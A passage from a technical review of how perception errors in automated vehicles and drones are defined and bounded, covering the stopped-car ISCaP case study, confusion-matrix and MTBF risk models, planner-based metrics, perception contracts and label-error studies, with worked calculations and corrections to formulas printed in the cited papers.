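Now suppose it rains in 10 per cent of these drives, and tests in dry weather have shown a rate of 10⁻⁶. The permitted rate r in rain follows from

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × r = 10⁻⁵

so r is 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. The component may fail 91 times as often in rain as in dry weather and still meet the target. This is useful to developers, who might otherwise spend money on improving dry-weather performance that is already good enough. It is less comforting to someone who drives mainly in a wet region, because the budget limits the average risk and not the risk on a rainy day.

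The target is also less strict than it looks. At ten frames a second, 10⁻⁸ per frame means about one crash every 2,800 hours of driving from this hazard alone.

### The stopped-car case study

Salay and colleagues analyzed one hazard in detail, a stopped car ahead. They tested PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on KITTI data from clear summer days in a small city. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h, processes ten frames a second, and brakes at 2.01 m/s² for comfort and 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. A tracker follows objects from frame to frame and drops one only after the network has missed it nine times in a row.

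At 40 km/h the scenario begins 34.7 metres from the stopped car, which lets the vehicle brake gently and stop 4 metres short. Using physics and simulation, the researchers looked for the shortest interruption in braking that would cause a crash. It lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, with the vehicle accelerating at 3.02 m/s² in the meantime. This is easy to check. By then the vehicle has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After the interruption it is moving at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and stopping in that distance requires

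9.4² / (2 × 15.5) ≈ 2.85 m/s²

This is almost exactly what the brakes can deliver. An interruption of 0.48 seconds lasts five frames, and the tracker drops the car only after nine misses, so the hazardous pattern is at least 14 misses of the car ahead, not necessarily consecutive. The longest approach has 55 frames.

The researchers then measured how often PointPillars missed the car ahead in single frames, separately for crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) and all others. They calculated the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames from the binomial distribution, which assumes that misses are independent.

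| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames with the car ahead missed | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on that share (99% confidence) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on how common such scenes are | 0.973 | 0.043 |

Weighting the two bounds by how common the scenes are gives a misperception rate of at most 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. Since the vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, the exposure is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022. With a crash rate of 1, the final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

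That is roughly one crash in 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres. The sample safety claim quoted at the start allows at most 89 crashes per million miles from all causes together, or one every 18,000 kilometres, so this result would not support it. But the result is an upper bound based on several pessimistic assumptions, so the real crash rate may be lower.

The case study also relies on labels and a matching rule. A frame counts as a miss if no predicted box matches the labelled car "well enough to be considered a true positive", but the paper does not specify how close the match must be. The case study also assumes that once the network has detected the car, everything else it reports about the car is right. A detector that places the rear of a bus 3.5 metres too far away would make no error under this pattern.

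### Bounds from few errors or none

Crowded scenes account for almost 90 per cent of the bound on the misperception rate, although the network missed slightly fewer cars in them. The reason is that there were only 67 crowded frames, with three misses among them. For the upper bound on a miss rate m measured on N frames, the paper uses the normal approximation

bound = m + z × √(m(1 − m)/N)

where z is 2.58 for 99 per cent confidence. Salay and colleagues consider this adequate when N is above 30, but with only three misses it is not. The exact binomial limit at the same confidence level is about 0.154 instead of 0.110. With that value, the chance of 14 or more misses in a crowded scene rises from 0.002 to about 0.036, and the final bound becomes about 16 times higher, at 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per frame.

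The approximation fails when a test finds no errors. If m is 0, the square root is also 0, and so is the bound, however few frames the engineers tested. One miss in 67 frames would give a bound of 5.3 per cent, but no misses would imply that the network never misses a car. A sounder estimate uses the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent frames is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5 per cent when p exceeds about 3/N. For 67 frames without an error, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is therefore about 4.5 per cent. To support a rate of 10⁻⁵ directly, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without an error.

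The paper calls its frame-level error rates risk-aware performance metrics because they count only misperceptions that belong to a hazardous pattern. The definition as printed in the 2021 paper has a slip:

m = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(x) ∉ fMP(y)]

Here fMP(y) is the set of hazardous outputs for the ground truth y, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Because ∉ means "not in", the formula counts the frames without a hazardous misperception, and PointPillars would score 0.948 in uncrowded scenes. The case study uses 0.052 as the error rate, so the symbol should be ∈, "in". An engineer who programmed the printed formula would get a metric that rises as the network improves and use it as a probability of failure.

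### Misses that come together

Suppose a network misses a car in 10 per cent of frames, and five misses in a row cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the chance that five given frames are all misses is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. But the misses could all have one lasting cause, such as low sun that blinds the camera throughout one approach in ten. The chance is then 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher. The miss rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so testing on unconnected frames cannot distinguish them.

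Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They consider it appropriate to assume that misses are independent for typical cars but not for unusual ones, since a network that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is under a tarpaulin and the network never recognises such cars. At least one approach in 1,000 would then contain the hazardous pattern, a rate ten times the bound in the case study. The average miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

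The case study's bound can also be far too high, because its pattern allows the 14 misses to be scattered, while the tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. If misses are independent and occur at the uncrowded rate of 0.067, the probability of nine in a row somewhere in 55 frames is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, nearly 10,000 times lower than the paper's bound for 14 scattered misses. If misses persist, the bound may instead be far too low, so measuring how long they last would improve it more than collecting more single frames.

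More recent work considers how long errors last. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports experiments that inserted perception errors into simulated driving, and finds that both the probability and the persistence of the errors significantly change their effect on safety. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the stopped-car scenario, including the nine misses for the tracker and the five more for a crash, to build a monitor that runs while the vehicle is driving. However, it counts even a single miss as hazardous if the missed car is within a set region ahead. This stricter rule makes sense for a monitor, which has to warn before the fourteenth miss, but it gives "hazardous misperception" a different meaning than in ISCaP.

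### Two tests by simulation

A hazardous misperception pattern could leave out dangerous sequences or include harmless ones. ISCaP proposes a simulation test for each problem. The case study reports no results from either test. It relies on the physical analysis for the first problem and sets the crash rate to 1 for the second.

To look for missing sequences, engineers would simulate randomly chosen drives of the scenario and check that every drive ending in a crash contains the pattern. This might well expose a gap in the stopped-car example. The nine extra misses apply only if the tracker is already following the car. If the car first comes into view 34.7 metres away, perhaps from behind a lorry, the tracker has no existing track to maintain. At 40 km/h the vehicle then has 13.1 metres, or 1.18 seconds, before even emergency braking is too late. Twelve misses in a row would therefore be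 enough to cause a crash, but the pattern requires 14 and would not include it.

This test needs many runs. In the budget example, the pattern may occur in one drive in 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crashes are rarer than that in drives without the pattern, engineers would need about 300,000 such drives with no crash.

The other test inserts random examples of the pattern into simulated drives and counts how many drives end in a crash. Some examples would not cause one. Salay and colleagues point out that two separate groups of nine misses are harmless because the tracker compensates for both. If only one drive in ten crashed, the permitted misperception rate in the budget example would rise from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.

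However, the result depends on how the program chooses the examples. If it scatters 14 misses at random over 55 frames, it produces nine consecutive misses only about once in 75,000 tries, and the simulated crash rate is close to zero. A real network that fails to detect a car under a tarpaulin misses it in 14 consecutive frames. The inserted sequences must therefore match the timing of the component's own errors.

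### Confusion matrices combined with temporal logic

ISCaP discards benign misperceptions. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep every misclassification and calculate its effect on the vehicle. They start with a confusion matrix, written as probabilities: C(y, x) is the chance that the component reports y when the truth is x. They combine it with the controller to get a Markov chain, a model in which the system moves from one state to the next with fixed probabilities:

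Pr(s₁ → s₂) = Σ C(y, x), over all reports y that make the controller move from s₁ to s₂

A standard program can then calculate the probability that the system satisfies a requirement in temporal logic.

In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells. It must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian on the pavement beside cell 57, and must not stop there if the pavement is empty or holds some other object. When there is a pedestrian, the component reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with 2/15 and "empty" with 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 can stop in time only if it slows down at every step. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop at the end. The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

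(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

The paper prints this as 0.895, a misplaced decimal point that turns a car that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

In the calculation, misclassifying the pedestrian as an object is harmless in the first nine steps but violates the requirement in the tenth. A list of errors compiled without considering the controller could not show this difference.

Badithela and colleagues draw a new report from the confusion matrix at every step, so they also assume independence. Here that assumption lowers the calculated probability that the car stops correctly. If the first report persisted for the whole approach, the car would stop correctly whenever that report was "pedestrian", which has a probability of 10/15, or about 0.67. Persistent errors are more dangerous when a crash requires several misses in a row, and less dangerous when one wrong report is enough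 to make the manoeuvre fail. An analyst therefore has to examine the controller to know whether assuming independence understates or overstates the risk.

They also tested the common view that safety requires maximising recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for an empty pavement, which violates another of its requirements. Maximising either precision or recall alone could not satisfy all the requirements. Engineers can use the method to choose a confidence threshold by its effect on the vehicle, but so far only for stationary surroundings. The method also assumes the same confusion matrix at every distance, although a real detector would misclassify a distant pedestrian more often than a near one.

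### Failure rates per hour

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, express the link between perception and crashes in hours. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. Their basic model multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where an error would cause a collision:

λ = Σ λₚ × p_S

The sum has one term for errors that make the situation seem safer than it is, such as a missed car, and one for errors that make it seem more dangerous, such as a false alarm. The mean time between failures is 1/λ.

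For motorway driving they took the situations from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Between 100 and 130 km/h, a vehicle was in a potentially dangerous situation 17.6 per cent of the time, usually because it was closing on a slower vehicle ahead. Averaged over all speeds, the figure was 19.9 per cent. To reach 10⁶ hours between collisions, the rate of severe misses must therefore stay below

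10⁻⁶ / 0.199 ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

or one in 200,000 hours. They estimate that human drivers on German motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about every 130,000 hours, so this target is roughly eight times better than human performance.

The calculation excludes false alarms because they seldom cause severe crashes in this setting. Even a false alarm that makes the car brake hard for a full second causes a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is following within 20 metres at 130 km/h.

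The researchers then ran the model in the other direction, from measured errors to a collision rate, again using PointPillars as the detector. In 1.4 hours of recordings from another dataset, PointPillars made three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. The model counts each frame separately, which gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper says per second) and a collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting the three misses instead would give a collision about every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring duration is a weakness, because one miss lasting 500 frames gives the same error rate as 100 misses of five frames each. They chose an academic detector with a recall of about 90 per cent to illustrate the method and treated every missed vehicle as stationary, so the 0.4 hours are not a forecast for any real car.

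Multiplying the two terms also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain makes this doubtful because it can both cause misses and lengthen braking distances. A single average can also hide differences between road types and speeds. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds that the same probability of perception failure reduces safety more on an open road than at an intersection at high speed, but more at an intersection at low speed. Developers who followed this result would improve detection on motorways first.

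### Metrics based on the planner

Oboril and colleagues call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision about safety. For a car ahead, they count a miss or a distance error if

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

Suppose the required distance is 50 metres. If the car is 45 metres away and the component reports 55, the planner wrongly treats the gap as safe, so the output counts as an error. If the car is 20 metres away and the component reports 49, the output is off by 29 metres but does not count as an error, because the planner treats the gap as unsafe either way. The rule works if the planner then brakes as hard as it can, but not if it bases its braking force on the reported distance.

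Other metrics run the planner once on the labels and once on the component's output, then compare the plans. If the planner assigns a probability to each possible action, they can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is an action's probability given the labels and q is its probability given the component's output. Suppose the planner, given the labels, brakes with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1. If the component misses the car ahead and these probabilities are reversed, D is about 1.76. If it misses a parked car instead and they change only to 0.88 and 0.12, D is about 0.002. The score distinguishes the two errors without anyone deciding in advance which car matters. But the score is only as good as the planner. If a planner's output doesn't depend on cyclists, D is zero when the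 component misses one.

A simpler approach estimates the danger from each object without running a planner. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) calculates recall separately for each level of collision risk. If a detector finds two of four vehicles, its overall recall is 0.5 whether it missed the two nearest or the two furthest away, but the separate figures distinguish these cases. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives each object a criticality, but still uses the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes to decide whether the object was detected. These metrics account for how much a miss matters, but the scoring rule still determines what counts as a miss.

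It is also unclear how much such a score adds to ordinary recall. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines several aspects of perception, including how long detection takes, into one safety score. In four of its results, the recall and safety score are 0.50 and 0.47, 0.13 and 0.13, 0.18 and 0.19, and 0.35 and 0.58. The two values differ by at most 0.03 in the first three results, so only the fourth would change an engineer's opinion of the system.

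### When the planner changes

One objection to all these definitions is that they depend on parts of the vehicle other than the perception component, so the same output from the same network can become an error because another team has changed the planner or the tracker. In the stopped-car example, if engineers make the tracker drop a car after four misses instead of nine, the hazardous pattern requires nine misses instead of 14. With the same miss rate of 0.067, the chance of the pattern in an uncrowded scene rises from about 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 96.

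ISCaP answers that most of the argument stays the same when the perception component changes, because its claims depend on the perception task, not on the network that performs it. When developers retrain the network, they only have to remeasure its frame-level error rates on the same test data, and a program can recalculate every bound higher in the argument. This is an advantage because developers retrain networks often, and rewriting a safety case takes a lot of work.

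It does not answer the objection about the planner. After the change to the tracker, engineers would have to rederive the figure of 14 and the formula that connects single misses to the pattern. The list of perceptual conditions would stay the same, since crowding and poor light do not depend on the tracker. The exposure would often stay the same too, unless, for example, the new planner avoids busy roads.

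Hazard-based error definitions reasonably depend on the planner, because a missed detection is more dangerous in a vehicle that drops objects from memory sooner. But this dependence means that a company supplying only the perception component cannot finish its error specification until the carmaker has settled the rest of the vehicle. It also means that hazard-based error rates cannot be compared between vehicles with different planners.

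The definition is hardest to apply to end-to-end driving systems, because one network produces the driving plan from sensor data and there may be no separate planner to analyse. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested two such systems, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions that included bad weather and failed sensors. When the cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 reported objects that were not there. A hazardous pattern consisting only of missed objects would therefore cover UniAD's failure but not ST-P3's.

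## Errors defined by what the controller can tolerate

A perception contract gives, for each true state of the vehicle, a set of reports that the controller can safely act on. An error is a report outside this set, so an inaccurate report inside it is acceptable. A hazardous misperception pattern, by contrast, describes errors that would cause a crash in a particular scenario. Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed perception contracts and applied them to cars, crop robots, aircraft and drones. Like the proposal to specify the vehicle instead of the network, this approach starts from a system-level requirement, but it produces a component-level requirement that engineers can test separately.

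### A lane-keeping example

Let x be a car's offset from the centre of its lane, with the car safe as long as x is between −1 and 1. The perception component reports an offset y, and the controller steers back by half of that amount:

next offset = x − 0.5y

The next offset is also between −1 and 1 if

2(x − 1) ≤ y ≤ 2(x + 1)

The table shows what happens when the report is 1.1 too low.

| True offset | Safe reports | Report that is 1.1 too low | Next offset |
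|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −1.1 | 0.55 (safe) |
| 0.5 | −1 to 3 | −0.6 | 0.80 (safe) |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | −0.1 | 1.05 (out of the lane) |

At the centre, the controller tolerates an error of 2 in either direction. At the edge, x = 1, a report of 0 is barely safe because the car stays where it is, but a report of −0.1 steers it out of the lane. A report of 4 is also safe there, since it only moves the car across to x = −1. Whether an error is acceptable therefore depends on the car's position and the error's direction as well as its size.

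A single tolerance for the whole lane could be no larger than 1. It would reject a report of 1.5 at the centre, although the car would stay well inside the lane.

### What is proved and what is only tested

In general, let x be the true state of the system (not an image, as in earlier formulas) and e the environment, such as the lighting. The component reports h(x, e), the controller g chooses an action, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states that the system should never leave, and E is the set of environments considered. A perception contract M assigns a set of reports M(x) to each state and has to meet two conditions:

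Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and every e in E

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every x in R and every y in M(x)

If both conditions hold and the system starts in R, the first report is in the contract, so the next state is in R, and the same argument applies to every later step. This argument does not assume that errors are independent, unlike the calculations for the stopped car, so a component could make the largest permitted error in every frame without causing a failure.

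Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller's code and the equations of motion. They cannot prove conformance in the same way because, as Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, nobody has a formal description of which images correspond to which true states. Engineers therefore have to test conformance on images whose true states are known.

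In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) build a contract by starting from safety. They fit a simple function to the network's average output in each part of the state space, then find the largest set of outputs around that average that keeps the vehicle safe. The contract is correct by construction, and they measure how often the real network's outputs fall inside it. The share was over 90 per cent in some conditions and much lower in others. Astorga and colleagues instead start from the network's outputs on a collection of images and look for a contract that includes all the acceptable outputs.

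The shape of the set affects which reports count as errors. In the lane example, the safe reports at x = 1 run from 0 to 4, but the largest safe interval centred on the truth runs only from 0 to 2, so a contract with that shape would treat a harmless report of 3 as an error. Astorga and colleagues compared their more flexible contracts with a 2022 version of the approach based on simple shapes. In the parts of the lane where the network sometimes failed, the simple shapes included an average of 51 per cent of its acceptable reports, while the flexible contracts included all of them.

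### How the requirement changes the error count

Astorga and colleagues tested a lane-keeping system that uses the LaneNet network. They collected 24,144 simulated images, each with the car's true offset and heading, and divided the possible offsets and headings into 40 regions. For each region, a learning program produced a candidate contract in the form of a small decision tree. A solver then searched for a report that the contract allowed but the requirement did not, and the program used any counterexample to revise the contract.

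Astorga and colleagues originally required the car to always get closer to the centre line and better aligned with it. This is easy with perfect perception but almost impossible without it. If the car is 1 centimetre right of the centre and the network places it 1 centimetre left, the controller steers it slightly further right and violates the requirement. They therefore relaxed the requirement for cars already near the centre and well aligned. With the same network and images, the number of regions where every report was acceptable rose from 22 to 30. The network made real errors in the other ten regions, some of them near the edge of the lane with the car facing outwards.

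The learned contracts can be surprising, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such rules by hand. One contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and heading slightly back towards it. If the component correctly reports a heading of 0.12 radians but understates the offset by 0.2 metres, the report satisfies the contract at 1.15 metres but violates it at 0.8 metres. As printed, the contract sets no limit on overstating the offset, presumably because the car's steering angle is limited.

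The proofs also have a small gap. The solver approximates some of the mathematics and can return false counterexamples. If it returns only false counterexamples, the program accepts the contract, which Astorga and colleagues acknowledge is technically not a proof.

The contracts were tested on new images in 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. Under the relaxed requirement, they classified more than 99.8 per cent of reports correctly in the 30 good regions. In the other ten, where the network makes errors, the figure was between 80 and 89 per cent, depending on the form of the contract.

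A contract can also identify an error that causes no immediate harm. In one simulated image, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. The car met the requirement at low speed but would have violated it at a higher speed. LaneNet's output violates the contract even at low speed, because the contract has to cover every speed in the model.

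### Refining a contract from data

Sometimes no contract covers every environment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, present an algorithm called DaRePC that looks for the environments in which one exists. It starts with a wide range of conditions and repeats these steps:

1. Sample states and environments, run the perception component on each, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of its reports.
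2. Compute every state that the vehicle could reach if its component gave any report the contract allows.
3. If all these states meet the requirement, accept the contract and the current range of environments.
4. If only some of them do, divide the starting states into smaller groups, remove environments where the reports are far from the truth, and fit a new contract.
5. If, at some moment, none of them do, return those starting states and environments as a counterexample.

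The chosen share is called the conformance. If a share p̂ of n sampled reports lies inside the contract, the true share p satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a margin of 1 percentage point and δ = 0.001, n has to be about 34,500. Strictly, this bound applies to a contract chosen before the samples were drawn, but DaRePC fits the contract to those samples. This probably matters little with so many samples and a simple contract, but a fresh test set would be safer.

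Li and colleagues tried the algorithm on two simulated systems. In one, an aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away, using a network that finds known points on the runway in the camera image. In the other, a drone flies through a series of gates and estimates its position by comparing camera images with expected ones.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the state | 6 | 12 |
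| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Required conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance when fitted | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Failures in accepted conditions | 0 of 30 flights | 0 of 20 flights |
| Failures in removed conditions | 8 of 10 flights | 19 of 20 flights |

The algorithm mostly ruled out very dim and very bright light for the aircraft, but it also found that glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points when ambient light was nearly normal and the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees. At the same sun angles in dim light, the sun made up for the darkness and the aircraft could land. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects. For a different set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated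 landings from it failed.

DaRePC handles glare by removing it from the permitted conditions. The contract then doesn't cover what the perception component reports under glare, and someone still has to make sure the aircraft doesn't attempt a landing in those conditions.

The formal proof does not cover the flights in accepted conditions, because it requires every report to be inside the contract. About 410 of the roughly 30,000 reports from the 30 landings were outside it, or about 14 per landing. All 30 landings still met the requirement, although one left the range of states that the algorithm had computed. The evidence for safe landing therefore comes mainly from the simulations, and by the rule of three, 30 landings without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

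Like the miss rate for the stopped car, the conformance figure does not show whether the bad reports are scattered or consecutive. A heavy aircraft responds slowly and may recover from one bad report, but perhaps not from 14 in a row.

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) change the requirement from staying in a safe region to converging on the planned path. They use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that must keep falling until the system is close enough, which for the landing aircraft means within 3.6 metres of the path. They also find conditions in which a contract exists, using Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports altered to vary the light and snow.

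### Inverse contracts

A car on the road cannot use a perception contract directly, because the contract needs the true state and the car has only the report. An inverse contract works backwards from the report to the states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

Suppose the lane-keeping component's estimate is always within 0.8 of the true offset. If it reports 0.5, the true offset is between −0.3 and 1.3. The controller can use this range instead of relying on the single number.

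In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a small neural network to produce such ranges for a real quadcopter. The quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high. For each position estimate, the inverse contract gave an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid did not fit in the box, the quadcopter moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that relied on its first estimate failed in nine.

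Under this approach, a position estimate can be half a metre off without being an error, as long as the ellipsoid contains the true position. The inverse contract makes an error when the ellipsoid misses the true position, which happened in 0.19 per cent of test measurements. Most of the position error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. When Sun and colleagues lengthened the delay by increasing the camera's image buffer from one to five, the contract's error rate rose to 11.05 per cent. A change to a software setting can therefore invalidate a contract even when the camera and the position-finding program stay the same.

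Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error rate, but the flight tests are much better evidence. The limit grows with the size of the neural network. Their network has roughly 11,000 parameters and was trained on 5,000 examples, so the limit is almost certainly above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

### Correcting reports on the road

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses inverse contracts to change what the controller receives. For each report, a program finds the range of possible true states, picks the riskiest one inside the safe set, and gives the controller the report that would be correct for that state. If the car ahead could be 20 to 30 metres away, the controller acts as if the distance were 20 metres.

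The paper proves that the corrected system is safe if the component conforms to the contract and the measure of risk is suitable. A measure is suitable if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This condition is reasonable for the distance to a car ahead, since braking hard enough for a gap of 20 metres is also enough for 30. The paper also gives distance from the lane centre as an example, but that measure does not meet the condition, because a car near the left edge has to steer right and a car near the right edge has to steer left.

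This can go wrong in the lane example. Suppose the true offset is −0.8 and the component reports 0, which is within its tolerance of 0.8. Without correction, the car stays at −0.8. The inverse contract gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8, and both ends are equally far from the centre. If the program picks 0.8, the controller moves the car by −0.4, to −1.2, so the correction causes the car to leave its lane.

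The experiments used a driving simulator in which a car had to follow another and stay in its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used real networks (LaneNet for the lane and YOLOv8, a 2023 detector, for the car ahead). The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe (73 per cent), and journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception.

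The paper attributes the 12 remaining failures to the inverse contract, because the true state was sometimes outside the range the contract gave. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. But the controller also mattered. With the same networks, inverse contract and weather, nine failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third. A controller that tolerates more error can apparently make up for some of the contract's mistakes.

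### When a misperception leaves the decision unchanged

A lane-keeping controller responds to small changes in a number, but many driving decisions are yes-or-no choices. Fränzle and Hein study when a misperception changes such a decision in their 2024 conference paper, *Safer Than Perception*. For example, before a car swerves around an obstacle, it checks a guard condition, a logical test that must be true before a risky manoeuvre may start. Here, the car's own lane must contain an obstacle and the oncoming lane must be free of traffic.

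Many misperceptions leave the answer unchanged. If the component mistakes a rubbish bin for a tyre, there is still an obstacle in the lane. If it finds only half of a parked car, that is also enough. Fränzle and Hein compare the result of the test on the component's output with its result on the ground truth, and count a false positive when the component's output permits a manoeuvre that the truth would forbid. (The paper's printed definition has these the wrong way round, but its calculations use the right version.)

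They also show that rewording the test can change how often it fails. Suppose the area ahead consists of 15 grid cells, and every relevant obstacle covers exactly six. The tests "at least one cell contains an obstacle" and "at least six cells contain an obstacle" always give the same answer with perfect perception, but they can give different answers with a component that detects an obstacle in 85 per cent of occupied cells and falsely reports one in 20 per cent of empty cells.

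| Cells required | Obstacle reported when there is none | Obstacle reported when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells makes needless swerves about 16 times rarer, but the car then fails to recognise one obstacle in six. Which wording is safer depends on what the test is for. When it checks the oncoming lane, the danger is that the component misses a car and the guard condition permits the swerve, so requiring only one cell is safer. Fränzle and Hein propose a program that finds the wording with the most correct permissions while keeping wrong ones below a set limit.

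The figures are based on the assumption that errors in different cells are independent, which Fränzle and Hein acknowledge is unrealistic for neighbouring cells. If a shadow causes a false report in all 15 cells at once in 20 per cent of cases, the false alarm rate is 20 per cent however many cells the test requires. The basic version of their program also becomes impractical with many more than 20 cells. They describe a shortcut for symmetrical cases but had no experimental results for it.

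Requiring the controller's decision to stay the same is a stricter standard than a perception contract. In the lane example, a report of 0.5 when the car is at the centre changes the steering but leaves the car safe, so it is an error only under the stricter standard. That standard is easier to apply when engineers know the guard condition but have no reliable model of how the surrounding traffic will move.

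### Why city traffic is harder

All the contract studies depend on knowing the true state during testing. Astorga and colleagues got it from a simulator, and Sun and colleagues from a motion-capture system in a 6-by-6-metre room. Engineers could fit a test car with accurate position sensors, but the pedestrians around it would not carry any. The pedestrians' true positions would have to come from labels, so the contract would inherit the class list, the labelling instructions and the labellers' mistakes.

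Conformance figures also apply only to the mixture of conditions in the samples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees require this mixture to stay the same in use. An aircraft that met the contract in 98.6 per cent of simulated frames might do worse with a wet runway or a scratched lens. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by verifying a model of the system and then checking statistically whether the guarantee still holds where the system will operate.

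Another approach models the camera image mathematically. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates limits on how the image can change with the state, and uses them to work out which states a vision-based controller can reach. This replaces sampling with proof, but the proof covers only changes that the geometric model describes. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) leaves the image out and assumes the worst possible error in the estimated state. Its case studies are a taxiing aircraft and a small rover.

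These systems have few variables. Even the drone has only 12. A street with 30 pedestrians has 120 variables if each pedestrian is described by a position and a velocity in two dimensions. The 2025 landing study checks its contracts by dividing the possible states into a grid. With ten intervals per variable, six variables give a million cells, and 120 give 10¹²⁰.

A runway or a lane is always there, so the component's error is a distance or an angle, and a ball or an ellipsoid around the true value can describe what the controller tolerates. The number of pedestrians changes from moment to moment, and if the component misses one altogether, the error can't be measured this way. The definition of a contract allows M(x) to include lists of objects with one missing, but engineers would have to work out which pedestrians the car can safely overlook in every arrangement of the street.

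## How error definitions are checked

A perception component can make no errors under the chosen definition and still be dangerous. The nuScenes benchmark leaves out people in wheelchairs, so more testing against it would never reveal that a detector misses them. Checking an error definition takes evidence from outside it, such as a crash, more careful labels, an independent list of hazards, or real photographs to compare with simulated ones.

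### Relabelling existing datasets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program compared the labels with a trained model's predictions and flagged likely mistakes. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they judged only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test set were wrong. In ImageNet's validation set, 2,916 of 50,000 were wrong, or 5.8 per cent. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the program did not flag.

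About half of the wrong labels had no obvious replacement. In 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet cases, most workers agreed on the label the program suggested. In the other 1,488, they saw both objects, saw neither, or reached no majority.

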